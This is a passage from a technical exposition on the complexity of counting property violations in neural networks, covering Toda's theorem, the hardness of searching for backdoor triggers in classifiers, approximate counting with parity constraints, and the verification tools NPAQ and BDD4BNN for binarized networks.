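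- **Or.** Combining the first two rules gives (F + 1) × (G + 1) + 1. For F = 2 and G = 3 this is 13, which is odd. For F = 2 and G = 4 it is 16, which is even.

Now take a question with two alternating parts, such as whether there is a u for which every v passes some test. For a fixed u, random conditions on v and the rules above produce a formula that, apart from a small chance of error, has an odd number of solutions w exactly when no v fails, which means that every v passes. We then need to decide whether any u has an odd number of solutions w. To do this, we add random conditions on u and count the pairs (u, w). This count adds up the number of w for each u that meets the conditions, so it is odd exactly when an odd number of those u have an odd number of w. In particular, it is odd if exactly one of them does. Each further alternation takes one more round of the same procedure.

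Fried and Yaron (2025) calculated in *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem* that this method turns a statement with three alternating blocks, 15 variables and 20 clauses into a formula with over 300 million clauses. Much of the growth comes from requiring the random conditions on v to work for every possible u at once, which textbooks mention only briefly. With 100 variables in u, 100 in v and a permitted error of one in a thousand, they calculate about 61,000 repetitions, compared with about 5,500 if the conditions had to work for only one u.

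The proof needs an odd number of solutions to survive, not exactly one, so it can use far fewer repetitions. Fried and Yaron adapt an older construction that leaves an odd number with probability 7/16 regardless of n, which cuts the repetitions from 61,000 to 133. They also prove that no method of this kind can raise that probability noticeably above ½ if it picks its conditions before seeing the formula and only removes solutions. Their prototype solver, which passes the resulting formula to an existing counting program, is not yet competitive with established solvers for such statements.

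For any fixed number of alternations, the formula's size is polynomial in the size of the original statement. That size grows exponentially with the number of alternations, so the theorem applies to each level of the hierarchy but gives no efficient method for statements with unlimited alternation.

### From parity to an ordinary count

The algorithm so far is randomised. For most choices of the random conditions, the final count is odd if the original statement is true and even if it is false. To remove the randomness, we want to know how many choices give an odd count. Adding up the counts for all choices is not enough, because the parity of the sum only shows whether the number of odd counts is odd or even.

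Toda's solution changes each count so that its remainder carries more information. It uses the polynomial

p(x) = 4x³ + 3x⁴.

If x is a multiple of M, then p(x) is a multiple of M². If x is one less than a multiple of M, then p(x) is one less than a multiple of M². The first claim holds because every term of p has a factor of x³. For the second, write x = −1 + jM and expand. The constant term is p(−1) = −4 + 3 = −1. The coefficient of jM is the slope of p at −1, which is 12x² + 12x³ = 12 − 12 = 0. Every other term is a multiple of M².

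Even numbers are multiples of 2, and odd numbers are one less than a multiple of 2. So we start with M = 2, and applying p repeatedly gives 4, 16, 256 and so on:

| Count x | p(x) | Remainder of p(x) on division by 4 | Remainder of p(p(x)) on division by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 351 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there are four random choices, with counts 1, 2, 3 and 1. Applying p twice turns each of the three odd counts into a number that leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 16, and turns the even count into a multiple of 16. The sum of the results has the same remainder as 3 × 15 = 45, which is 13. Since 16 − 13 = 3, three of the four choices gave an odd count. This is a majority, so the original statement is true.

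R random bits give 2ᴿ choices, and the modulus must be larger than that. After k applications the modulus is 2 to the power 2ᵏ, so 20 applications are enough for a million random bits. Each application multiplies the formula's size by a constant factor, so the size stays polynomial after about log R applications.

Because the polynomial has no negative coefficients, we can turn a formula with x solutions into one with p(x) solutions. There are x³ ways to choose three solutions independently, and attaching one of four labels to each choice gives 4x³. Choosing four solutions and one of three labels gives 3x⁴. If we then treat the random bits as additional variables, a single formula covers all the random choices, and its number of solutions is the sum we want. The translation into a network turns this number into a violation count. We can then decide the original statement without randomness,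 using one call to the exact counter and one division.

The last step uses only the remainder of an enormous number. An estimate that is correct to within one part in a billion would give no information about the remainder, so the argument fails for approximate counts. (These are in fact much easier to obtain: a randomised algorithm can compute them with an NP oracle.)

### Searching for a backdoor trigger

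One problem at the second level of the hierarchy comes from network security. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network, typically through its training data. The network works normally unless its input contains a *trigger*, such as a small patch of fixed pixels in an image, in which case it returns the class the attacker chose.

In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm defines the search for a trigger using a ReLU network, a set of input positions (the patch), a finite list of values allowed there, a domain described by linear inequalities, and a target class. The problem is to decide whether the patch can be filled so that the network returns the target class for every input in the domain, once the patch has overwritten part of that input. The trigger is *quantised*, meaning that its values come from the finite list, but the other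 input values can be any real numbers within the domain.

Wurm proves that this problem is complete for the second level of the hierarchy when the network uses ReLU neurons. The problem is in that level because we can guess the patch, which has a short description, and then ask the ordinary verification question about the remaining inputs. To prove hardness, he starts from a standard complete problem, which asks whether some setting of the variables u makes a formula in u and v false for every setting of v. He feeds the formula into the rounding network, whose output M reaches the number of clauses m if the formula has a solution and never exceeds m − 1 otherwise. The new network has two outputs, M and the constant m − ½. The patch sets each input for u to 0 or 1, and the target class is the one chosen when the constant is larger. A trigger is then exactly a setting of u that leaves the formula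 without a solution.

For example, the formula (u or v) and (u or not-v) has two clauses, so the constant is 1.5. With u = 0, the formula requires v to be both true and false. M is then |2v − 1|, capped at 1, so the constant is larger for every real v and u = 0 is a trigger. With u = 1, M is 2 for every v, so the other class has the higher score.

Toda's theorem covers this problem, so an exact violation counter would solve it in polynomial time. The method uses the random conditions and the polynomial to detect a perfect trigger, even if only one exists. Counting the violations for each patch separately would take far too long, because a 10 × 10 patch of black and white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible fillings. A single plain count over all combinations of patch and input would give only the average number of violations per patch, and one perfect trigger would be undetectable in that average.

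A yes/no verifier is much weaker at finding triggers. If polynomially many verification calls were enough to find them, every problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy would have a similar algorithm, and the hierarchy would collapse. Wurm concludes that no scanner that makes a bounded number of verification calls can be complete. Practical tools such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically through candidate triggers, and his result suggests that some such search is unavoidable. But the result concerns the worst case, and many real networks may be easy to scan.

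The proof requires patch values to come from a finite list. If they can be any real numbers, an attacker can set a variable to ½, where the rounding network evaluates both the variable and its negation to false. Wurm gives the example of the single clause (u or not-u or u), which is always true. Setting u to 0 or 1 never gives a trigger, but setting it to ½ does. With real-valued patches, the problem still belongs to the second level, but nobody knows whether it is as hard as the finite version. Wurm suggests that such in-between values might explain why some detection tools, which search over continuous values, reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, but he offers no experiments to test the idea.

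### Why exact counting is more than NP with overhead

The same argument applies to counting itself. If an algorithm could compute exact violation counts with polynomially many calls to a yes/no verifier, then by Toda's theorem, polynomially many such calls would solve every problem in the hierarchy, and the hierarchy would collapse to its second level or below. So unless the hierarchy collapses, exact counting requires more than finding violations repeatedly. *New Hardness Results for the Permanent Using Linear Optics* (2016) reaches the related conclusion that an efficient algorithm for any problem that is hard for PP, for #P or for the parity of a count would also collapse the hierarchy.

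This conclusion assumes that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. That assumption is unproven, and it is stronger than assuming that P and NP differ, because the hierarchy could still collapse at a higher level even if they do. Nor is P = NP known to make exact counting easy. Every level of the hierarchy would then be in P, but some #P problems might still not be solvable in polynomial time.

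### Choosing what to fix, and then counting

Wurm's definition requires a trigger to work on every input. Many attackers would settle for one that works on most inputs, but this weaker requirement appears to make the search harder. With binary inputs, the problem is to decide whether some patch gives the target class on more than half of the inputs. This is a network version of E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a given subset of a formula's variables can be set so that most settings of the others satisfy the formula.

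E-MAJ-SAT is complete for **NP^PP**, the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an efficient algorithm can check with a PP oracle. Here the proof is the patch, and the oracle checks whether it works on more than half of the inputs. The class contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, because Toda's algorithm needs only the oracle. *NP^#P = ∃PP and other remarks about maximized counting* (2022) uses the same observation to show that deciding how large a count can become when we choose some of the variables first is hard for every level of the hierarchy. An exact counter does not seem to be enough for such problems, because it can evaluate any one choice, but there are exponentially many and nobody knows how to avoid trying them. Akmal and Williams describe E-MAJ-SAT as essentially intractable even with access to a counter.

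In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) found the same difficulty in identifying which features of an input account for a classifier's decision. For a classifier with binary inputs and a particular input, they call a set of features *δ-relevant* if fixing those features at their current values and drawing all others at random leaves the decision unchanged with probability at least δ. The problem is to decide whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists.

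Their paper illustrates classifiers with the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not-x₃", which a small ReLU network can compute. For the input (1, 1, 1) the decision is 1, and the probabilities are easy to work out:

| Features fixed at 1 | Probability that the decision stays 1 |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| x₁, or x₂ | 3/4 |
| x₃ | 1/4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₃ | 1/2 |

One feature is enough for δ = 0.75, and two are needed for δ = 0.9. Fixing more features can also lower the probability. For example, fixing x₃ lowers it because the current value of x₃ makes the decision less likely. We therefore cannot simply keep adding features until the probability is high enough.

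Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is NP^PP-complete for ½ ≤ δ < 1. It is in NP^PP because a nondeterministic machine can guess the set, pad the function to move the threshold to ½, and use the PP oracle to check whether the set's probability reaches δ. For δ = 1 the PP oracle is unnecessary, because checking that the decision never changes is in coNP.

The hardness proof translates E-MAJ-SAT, where we choose values for variables, into a problem where we can only choose which given values to keep. It makes two copies of each variable that we could set, and gives one copy the value 0 and the other the value 1. Keeping the first copy stands for choosing 0, and keeping the second stands for choosing 1. The unfixed copy is random and may disagree with the fixed one. If any pair disagrees, a coin flip replaces the result of the formula. Disagreements therefore contribute exactly ½,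 and the overall probability is

½ + (q − ½) × (probability that all pairs agree),

where q is the share of the remaining assignments that satisfy the formula under the chosen values. This is above ½ exactly when q is. Two further changes complete the proof. Padding moves the threshold from ½ to δ, and extra clauses make it useless to spend the budget of k features on anything except the copies.

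Much of this difficulty comes from probabilities that lie extremely close to δ. If we only need to tell whether some set of k features reaches δ or every such set stays below δ − γ, for a fixed gap γ, random sampling can replace the PP oracle. For γ = 0.1, about 220 random inputs are enough to judge one set correctly with probability at least 2/3, however many features there are. We would still have to search over the sets. Wäldchen and colleagues show that, even with the gap, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within a factor of d¹⁻ᵅ of the smallest relevant set's size unless P equals NP, where d is the number of features and α is any fixed number above 0.

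## Approximate counting with a yes/no solver on binarized networks

An exact violation counter would be enough to solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, but estimating the count with a small relative error requires only a yes/no verifier and random bits. The method goes back to work by Michael Sipser and Larry Stockmeyer between 1983 and 1985. It randomly thins out the violations until only a few are left, counts those, and scales the result back up. According to *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter* (2013), Stockmeyer's algorithm was deterministic but used an oracle for the second level of the hierarchy. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani built on it to create a randomised algorithm that needs only an NP oracle.

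### Thinning out the violations

Suppose every setting of a network's n input bits is in the domain, and let V be the unknown number of violations. The thinning uses m random parity constraints of the kind Valiant and Vazirani used to isolate a single solution. Each constraint fixes whether the sum of a random subset of the input bits is even or odd. The inputs that meet all m constraints form a *cell*.

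A single constraint keeps any given violation with probability ½, so m constraints keep it with probability 1/2ᵐ. The expected number of violations in the cell is therefore

μ = V / 2ᵐ.

This is only useful if the actual number is usually close to μ. Consider two different violations. They differ in at least one bit, and whether that bit is in the random subset is itself a coin flip. The two sums therefore have the same parity with probability ½, and a constraint keeps both violations with probability ¼, exactly as if it treated them independently. For independent pairs the variances add up, so the number of violations in the cell has variance

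V × (1/2ᵐ) × (1 − 1/2ᵐ),

which is less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a random quantity lands at distance d or more from its mean with probability at most variance/d².

Suppose 5,000 of 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) are violations:

| Constraints | Average inputs in the cell | Expected violations | Standard deviation | Relative to expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 312.5 | 17.1 | 5% |
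| 7 | 8,192 | 39.1 | 6.2 | 16% |
| 8 | 4,096 | 19.5 | 4.4 | 23% |
| 9 | 2,048 | 9.8 | 3.1 | 32% |
| 12 | 256 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 90% |

With eight constraints, Chebyshev's inequality gives a probability of at least 79% that the cell holds between 10 and 29 violations. Multiplying a count in that range by 2⁸ = 256 gives an estimate between 2,560 and 7,424.

This calculation does not depend on the total number of inputs. If the same 5,000 violations were among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, eight constraints would still leave about 19.5 of them, but random testing would need more than 10²⁶ runs on average to find one.

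### From cells to an estimate

We don't know V, so we don't know how many constraints to use. The algorithm finds out by asking:

1. Fix a threshold t, say 30.
2. With 0, 1, 2, … constraints, ask whether the cell holds at least t violations.
3. Stop at the first "no". If this happens after m constraints, output t × 2ᵐ/√2.

The question in step 2 belongs to NP, because a list of t different violations in the cell proves a "yes". (If the answer is "no" without any constraints, there are so few violations that a handful of further questions counts them exactly.)

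The algorithm can go wrong by stopping too early, when the expected size μ is still 2t or more. The cell must then hold fewer than half the expected number of violations, which has probability at most μ/(μ/2)² = 4/μ. Since μ doubles with each constraint we remove, these probabilities add up to at most 4/t. The algorithm can also stop too late, if the first cell with μ at or below t/2 still holds t violations, which has probability at most 2/t. For t = 30, the two bounds add up to 6/30, or 20%.

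In all other cases μ lies between t/4 and 2t when the algorithm stops, and the output is within a factor of 2√2 (about 2.8) of the true count. For the 5,000 violations, the output is 5,431 if the algorithm stops at eight constraints, 2,715 if it stops at seven, and 10,861 if it stops at nine.

If we run the algorithm 15 times with fresh constraints and take the median, the result can be wrong only if at least eight runs are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.4%. But the median is still only guaranteed to be within a factor of 2.8 of the true count.

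We can narrow the factor by putting k copies of the network side by side, each with its own inputs, and counting the combined inputs that give a violation in every copy. There are Vᵏ of these. Estimating Vᵏ within a factor of 3 and taking the k-th root gives an estimate of V within a factor of 3 to the power 1/k. Twelve copies bring this factor below 1.1, so the relative error is under 10%. In the example, the twelve copies have 240 input bits and about 2.4 × 10⁴⁴ violations, and the algorithm typically stops at around 143 constraints. Stopping one constraint too early or too late changes the estimate of V by only 6%. The number of copies grows in proportion to 1/ε, so the procedure takes polynomial time in the network's size and 1/ε, not counting the oracle's work.

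Practical counters usually use larger cells instead and count the violations in them exactly. For Chebyshev's inequality to guarantee a relative error of at most 10% with a failure probability of at most 20%, a cell needs about 500 expected violations, and the solver has to find all the violations in it.

### The thinned-out question is still a verification question

The oracle in this algorithm has to handle parity constraints, which are not part of the usual language for network properties. For binary inputs, however, a small ReLU network can check them. Let s be the sum of the k bits in a constraint. Then

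p(s) = max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) + 2·max(0, s − 2) − 2·max(0, s − 3) + …,

with k terms in all, zigzags between 0 and 1. It is 0 if s is even and 1 if s is odd. For two bits, this is precisely the two-sensor alarm that falls silent when both sensors trigger.

Let v be 1 for violations of the original network and 0 for other inputs, and let q be the number of parity constraints that an input breaks. A constraint that asks for an even sum contributes p to q, and one that asks for an odd sum contributes 1 − p. The output

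w = max(0, v − q)

is then 1 for violations inside the cell and 0 for everything else. With 20 inputs and eight constraints, the zigzags take about 80 extra neurons, since a random subset contains ten bits on average.

To check for t violations at once, we place t copies of this network side by side and read each copy's input as a binary number. We then use linear inequalities to require that these numbers increase from copy to copy, so no violation appears twice. If the verifier also returns the violation it finds, it is simpler to find one violation, exclude it, and run the verifier again until we have t violations or it finds no more.

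The construction requires binary inputs, so a verifier that works with real numbers also needs the gadgets that reject every value strictly between 0 and 1. Even with these gadgets, parity is awkward for such verifiers. Many of them replace each neuron with a looser linear description to reduce computation, but the point with every coordinate at ½ is both an average of inputs with even sums and an average of inputs with odd sums, so a purely linear description cannot separate the two groups.

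### How many questions, and how much randomness

Adding constraints one at a time takes up to n questions. If we keep the old constraints when we add a new one, each cell lies inside the previous one, and the answers switch from "yes" to "no" exactly once. Binary search then finds the switch with about log₂ n questions, or seven for a network with 100 inputs.

Stockmeyer showed that using on the order of log n queries is essentially optimal for yes/no oracles. For a fixed relative error, an algorithm must be able to return a number of different estimates that grows in proportion to n. With q yes/no answers it can reach at most 2ᵠ outcomes, so q must grow like log n.

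A SAT solver decides whether a formula has a satisfying assignment and returns one if it exists. The n bits of that assignment might let an algorithm make fewer calls than it would with only a yes/no answer. Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Model Counting*, proved that they do not help much, because the number of calls must still grow like log n, up to a factor of log log n. They consider a family of problems in which each has about half as many solutions as the one before, so estimating the count amounts to identifying the problem. The solutions that the solver returns reveal very little about which problem it is. The bound holds even if the solver picks each solution uniformly at random and the queries are exponentially long.

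A solver that returns solutions does help with the closely related task of drawing a solution at random. Chakraborty and colleagues point to an algorithm that does this with about log n calls to such a solver, but would need about n log n calls to a yes/no oracle.

The lower bound applies to algorithms that learn about the solutions only by asking which of them lie in chosen sets. A method that reads the formula or the network directly can avoid these queries. In practice, the time each call takes matters more than the number of calls, since there are only seven and each may take exponential time.

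*Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025) summarises two ways to remove the coin flips. With an oracle for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can estimate any #P count, which places approximate counting within the third level. Shaltiel and Umans showed that, under an unproven assumption about circuit size, a deterministic algorithm needs only an NP oracle and can choose all its oracle queries in advance. One sufficient assumption is that some problem solvable in exponential time requires exponentially large circuits, even when the circuits can use an NP oracle.

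Toda's theorem implies that estimating the count is strictly easier than computing it exactly, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If P equals NP, estimating would also take polynomial time, but nobody has shown that exact counting would.

Hitchcock and colleagues also describe Köbler, Schöning and Toran's extension to a broader kind of count, the number of different outputs a nondeterministic machine can produce. In a backdoor search, this covers counting the ways to fill a patch so that at least one image reaches the attacker's class. The parity constraints apply only to the bits of the patch, and the oracle looks for a suitable image for each filling. Counting the fillings that work on *every* image is a different problem, because the oracle would have to decide a "for all" question.

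### Why binarized networks suit the method

*Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks and Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to apply hashing-based counting to neural networks. Its tool, NPAQ (Neural Property Approximate Quantifier), handles *binarized networks*, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. These networks need little memory, run fast on small devices, and translate directly into logic, so a SAT solver can serve as the oracle.

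The preprint by Baluta and colleagues works through the translation of one neuron. The neuron adds three inputs, each +1 or −1, and a bias of −2. It then rescales the sum with constants learned in training (a step called batch normalisation) and outputs +1 if the result is at least 0:

0.8 × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 + 0.37) + 2 ≥ 0.

This simplifies to x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ −0.87. If b of the inputs are +1, their sum is 2b − 3, so the condition becomes b ≥ 1.065. Since b is a whole number, the neuron fires exactly when at least two of its three inputs are +1. Every neuron in a binarized network reduces in the same way to a *cardinality constraint* of the form "at least k of these literals are true", where k is a whole number.

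### Counting is still #P-hard with weights of ±1

Baluta and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-hard for binarized networks too. Their reduction has one neuron for each clause of a formula and a final neuron that fires if all clause neurons do.

The proof in the preprint has two slips. First, a neuron for a clause with m literals fires if the sum of its inputs plus m is at least 0. Each input is ±1, so the sum is never below −m and the neuron always fires. Adding m − 1 instead of m fixes this. Second, the construction gives every literal its own input, so two copies of the same variable can take different values unless the property rules this out. For the two-clause formula (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not-x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃), the network would have 7 × 7 = 49 violations, although the formula has six solutions.

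A small change settles both points and also keeps every weight at +1 or −1, so that no neuron has to leave out a connection. Give each variable two inputs, x and x′, and let the property's domain require x′ = −x. A clause neuron then treats each variable in one of three ways:

- **The variable appears in the clause.** Weights +1 and −1 contribute x − x′ = 2x.
- **Its negation appears.** Weights −1 and +1 contribute −2x.
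- **Neither appears.** Weights +1 and +1 contribute x + x′ = 0.

For a clause with three literals on different variables, the total is −6 if all three are false and at least −2 otherwise. With a bias of 4, the neuron fires exactly when the clause is satisfied. The output neuron adds up the clause neurons' outputs and fires if the sum equals the number of clauses. Within the domain, the inputs that make it fire correspond one to one with the formula's solutions. The two-clause example has six inputs. Eight of their 64 settings are in the domain, and six of those eight are violations.

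Counting is also in #P, because the inputs are short and the network runs fast, so the problem is #P-complete. An FPRAS would imply NP = RP here as well, which is why Baluta and colleagues use a solver.

### From neurons to a formula that keeps the count

NPAQ has to translate each cardinality constraint into clauses, the input a SAT solver takes. It uses a circuit that sorts the literals so that the true ones come first, and then checks whether the k-th one is true. The formula needs extra variables for the circuit's internal wires, and these can distort the count. For example, the clauses for "x₁ and x₃ are both true" leave one internal variable free, so the formula has two satisfying assignments although only one input meets the constraint.

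NPAQ avoids the problem by counting the different settings of the input variables and ignoring the internal ones. Baluta and colleagues prove that every step of their encoding preserves this count, and that joining the formulas for many neurons does too. The formula grows linearly with the size of the network, and the largest formula had about 3.5 million variables and 6.2 million clauses.

NPAQ counts with ApproxMC3, a program based on random parity constraints. Chakraborty and colleagues note that ApproxMC differs from Stockmeyer's algorithm in several ways, including its reliance on a solver that can return solutions. ApproxMC lists these solutions until no solutions remain in the cell or it reaches the threshold.

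### What NPAQ could count

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 networks with 4,692 to 53,010 parameters. The shallowest architecture had one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and the largest had three, with 200, 100 and 100 neurons. Some networks classified images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 black-and-white pixels, and the others predicted from 66 binary features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

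They derived 1,056 counting problems from these networks and allowed each one 24 hours on a single processor core. By default they set ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so that the estimate lies within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%. NPAQ solved 1,025 problems (97.1%), most of them in less than 12 hours. Of the 31 failures, 27 involved the largest architecture. The share of inputs that satisfied the condition had little effect on the running time, as expected from a method that always reduces the count to a small cell.

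Tighter guarantees were expensive. For a network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons, Baluta and colleagues counted the profiles for which a change in one personal attribute raises the predicted income above $50,000. The running times in hours were:

| ε | δ | Marital status | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
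| 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.79 | 3.10 | 3.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 15.74 | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.48 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 24 | 14.68 | 15.48 |

Reducing ε from 0.8 to 0.1 multiplied the running time by a factor of 11 to 26. Each halving of δ added roughly the same amount of time, about seven hours for marital status, because the failure probability of a median falls exponentially with the number of repetitions. The estimates changed little, with the largest and smallest for gender differing by about 10%, so the counter seems to have been much more accurate in these cases than its guarantee.

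The loose default tolerance makes it harder to compare networks. If each estimate may be off by a factor of 1.8 in either direction, the guarantee establishes that one network has more violations than another only if its estimate is more than 1.8² = 3.24 times as large. Baluta and colleagues counted *adversarial examples*, images that differ from a given image in a few pixels and are classified differently. The averages for the four architectures ranged from 518 to 789 for changes of up to two pixels, and from 16.8 million to 29.1 million for up to five. In both cases the largest average is less than twice the smallest, so the guarantee does not establish the ranking, though it may still be right, given how stable the estimates were. The paper also states that the one-layer architecture had fewer adversarial examples than all the others, but in its table the network with layers of 100 and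 50 had fewer for changes of up to four pixels.

These neighbourhoods are also small. A 10 × 10 image has 75,287,520 variants that differ in exactly five pixels. A binarized network of this size takes only a few thousand machine instructions per image, so one core could test all the variants in minutes and get the exact count, although Baluta and colleagues consider such sets too large to check one by one. On the largest architecture, NPAQ timed out on 17 of 30 images at this distance.

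The backdoor experiments are a better match for the method, because 2⁹⁶ images contain the trigger, too many to enumerate. Baluta and colleagues asked how many of these images the network assigns to the attacker's class. But the lowest share in the preprint is 0.15%, and at that rate about 17,000 random images would give the same guarantee. Hashing has a clear advantage only for much rarer events. One income result may be such a case. For one network and one direction of change in marital status, the preprint lists 0.00%, and sampling alone could not show whether the true number is zero.

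The same experiments show how much a count depends on treating all inputs as equally likely. One network put 77.7% of the test images with a trigger into the attacker's class, but only 0.19% of the 2⁹⁶ possible images with that trigger. Almost all of those possible images are visual noise that no camera would produce. Baluta and colleagues mention weighted counting, which would give likely inputs more weight, as future work.

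### Building a diagram first

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gets exact counts by turning a binarized network into a *binary decision diagram*, a flow chart in which each node tests one input bit and has one arrow for 1 and one for 0. Every path tests the bits in the same order and ends at "yes" or "no". The tool merges parts of the chart that would behave identically, which can make the diagram far smaller than a list of all inputs.

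The neuron that fires if at least two of three bits are 1 needs four nodes. We can compute the share of inputs that lead to "yes" from the bottom up, where each node's share is the average of the shares its two arrows lead to:

| Node | If the bit is 1 | If the bit is 0 | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third bit, one 1 so far | yes | no | 1/2 |
| Second bit, one 1 so far | yes | third bit (1/2) | 3/4 |
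| Second bit, no 1 so far | third bit (1/2) | no | 1/4 |
| First bit | second bit (3/4) | second bit (1/4) | 1/2 |

Four of the eight inputs make the neuron fire. The calculation visits each node once, so counting takes time proportional to the size of the diagram.

A single neuron's diagram is always manageable, because it only has to track how many literals have been true so far. The constraint "at least k of n" needs k × (n − k + 1) nodes, which is about 154,000 for a threshold of 392 among 784 inputs. When the tool combines neurons and layers, the diagram has to track many of these counts at once and can grow exponentially. No method can always build the diagram in polynomial time unless exact counting, and every other problem in #P, can also be solved in polynomial time. The diagram's size also depends on the order of the bits, and finding the best order is NP-hard.

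Zhang and colleagues keep the diagrams small by restricting them to a region of inputs, such as all images within a certain number of pixel changes of a given image, and by ignoring combinations of neuron values that cannot occur in that region. Their tool, BDD4BNN, handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. An earlier tool, which learned the diagram by querying the network, was limited to about 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. In their own comparison on adversarial examples, BDD4BNN was between 5 and 1,340 times faster than NPAQ. NPAQ's largest networks had twice as many hidden neurons as BDD4BNN's, but only 100 inputs.

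NPAQ must run again for each new question, and it takes longer when the guarantee is tighter. BDD4BNN may run out of time or memory before it finishes a diagram, but a finished diagram gives exact counts for every class with little extra computation. Zhang and colleagues use these counts to find how many pixels can change before the share of adversarial examples exceeds a chosen limit. They reuse existing diagrams as they enlarge or shrink the region one pixel at a time. They don't use a binary search because the share does not always rise as the region grows, so the search could miss the point where it first crosses the limit.

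## Networks whose violations are very rare

Counters based on random parity constraints handle rare violations about as well as common ones, but each call to their solver can take exponential time. Without a solver, rarity becomes the main obstacle. If 10% of inputs are violations, thirty random inputs will usually include one, but no feasible number of samples is likely to include a single violation among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs.

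Knowing that the network has at least one violation does not make estimation easier, even though the earlier argument that an FPRAS would imply NP = RP depends entirely on the case of zero violations.

### One violation known in advance

Take a network that checks a formula with n variables and V solutions. Its inputs x₁, …, xₙ are binary, and its output v is 1 for solutions and 0 otherwise. We add a selector input d and k further inputs z₁, …, z_k, and define the new output as

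w = max(0, v − d) + max(0, d + x₁ + … + xₙ + z₁ + … + z_k − n − k).

An input is a violation if w is at least 1. The first term is 1 if d is 0 and the x values satisfy the formula. The z values don't affect this term, so each solution produces 2ᵏ violations. The second term is 1 only if all n + k + 1 inputs are 1, which adds one violation that we built in. The new network therefore has 2ᵏ × V + 1 violations.

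| Formula | n | k | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clauses, six solutions | 3 | 10 | 6,145 | 37.5% |
| Eight clauses, no solution | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0.006% |
| One solution | 100 | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ + 1 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |
| No solution | 100 | 100 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

The counts in the last two rows differ by a factor of about 10³⁰, but random sampling would find no violations in either network. Telling such networks apart is NP-hard, since the count is 1 if the formula has no solution and at least 2ᵏ + 1 if it has one. The problem remains NP-hard even if the algorithm is given the planted violation, because that violation contains no information about the formula.

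This rules out very crude estimates too. Suppose an algorithm's estimate is always within a factor F of the true count. The estimate is then at most F when the count is 1, and at least (2ᵏ + 1)/F when the count is at least 2ᵏ + 1. These ranges don't overlap if F² is below 2ᵏ + 1. With 100 variables and 9,899 free inputs, the network has 10,000 inputs, and an algorithm accurate to within a factor of 2⁴⁹⁴⁹ would decide whether the formula has a solution.

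Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better in the worst case than a guess that ignores the network. If we know that the count lies between 1 and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, the guess 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ is always within a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰⁰. In general, for a network with N binary inputs and at least one violation, the guess 2 to the power N/2 is within a factor of 2 to the power N/2. Estimating the count to within a factor of 2 to the power (N − Nᵋ)/2 is NP-hard for every fixed ε above 0.

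The construction also works for volumes if we use the earlier gadgets that treat [0, 1/3] as false and [2/3, 1] as true and penalise values of x and d in between. The planted violation then becomes a cube of volume 1/3ᴺ, where N = n + k + 1. If the formula has a solution, the total volume of violations is at least 3ᵏ + 1 times that of the cube.

In practice, we may only need to know whether the rate is below a low threshold or above a high one, with either answer acceptable in between. Chakraborty et al., in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, propose this kind of gap for applications that compare a probability with a threshold, and report that it allows efficient decisions in practice if an NP oracle is available. The oracle matters because, as the planted violation shows, the question remains NP-hard even with thresholds as far apart as 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻³¹ for 100 variables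 and 100 free inputs.

### Formulas that are easy to satisfy

Even with a planted violation, the difficult part of the network is a formula that may have no solution, but estimation can be just as hard for formulas that obviously have one. A *monotone* formula contains no negations, so setting every variable to true satisfies it. *FPTAS for Counting Monotone CNF* (2013) states that if variables may appear in six clauses, counting the solutions of monotone formulas has no FPRAS unless NP = RP.

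Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied monotone formulas and Horn formulas, the latter having at most one variable without a negation in each clause. He showed that even estimating the number of solutions is intractable for most of the classes he considered, although an algorithm can find a solution in linear time. Later authors credit the 1996 journal version with showing that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can estimate the count for N variables to within a factor of 2^(N^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0.

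A short derivation confirms this factor for monotone formulas with two variables per clause. In such a formula, each clause (a or b) requires at least one of a and b to be true. Finding the largest set of variables that can all be false together is the maximum independent set problem, which is NP-hard.

We replace each variable by r copies, and each clause (a or b) by the r² clauses that join a copy of a with a copy of b. These clauses hold exactly when all copies of a are true or all copies of b are true. Call a variable "broken" if at least one of its copies is false. The broken variables must then form a set that could be false together in the original formula, and each of them has 2ʳ − 1 possible settings. The number of solutions is therefore

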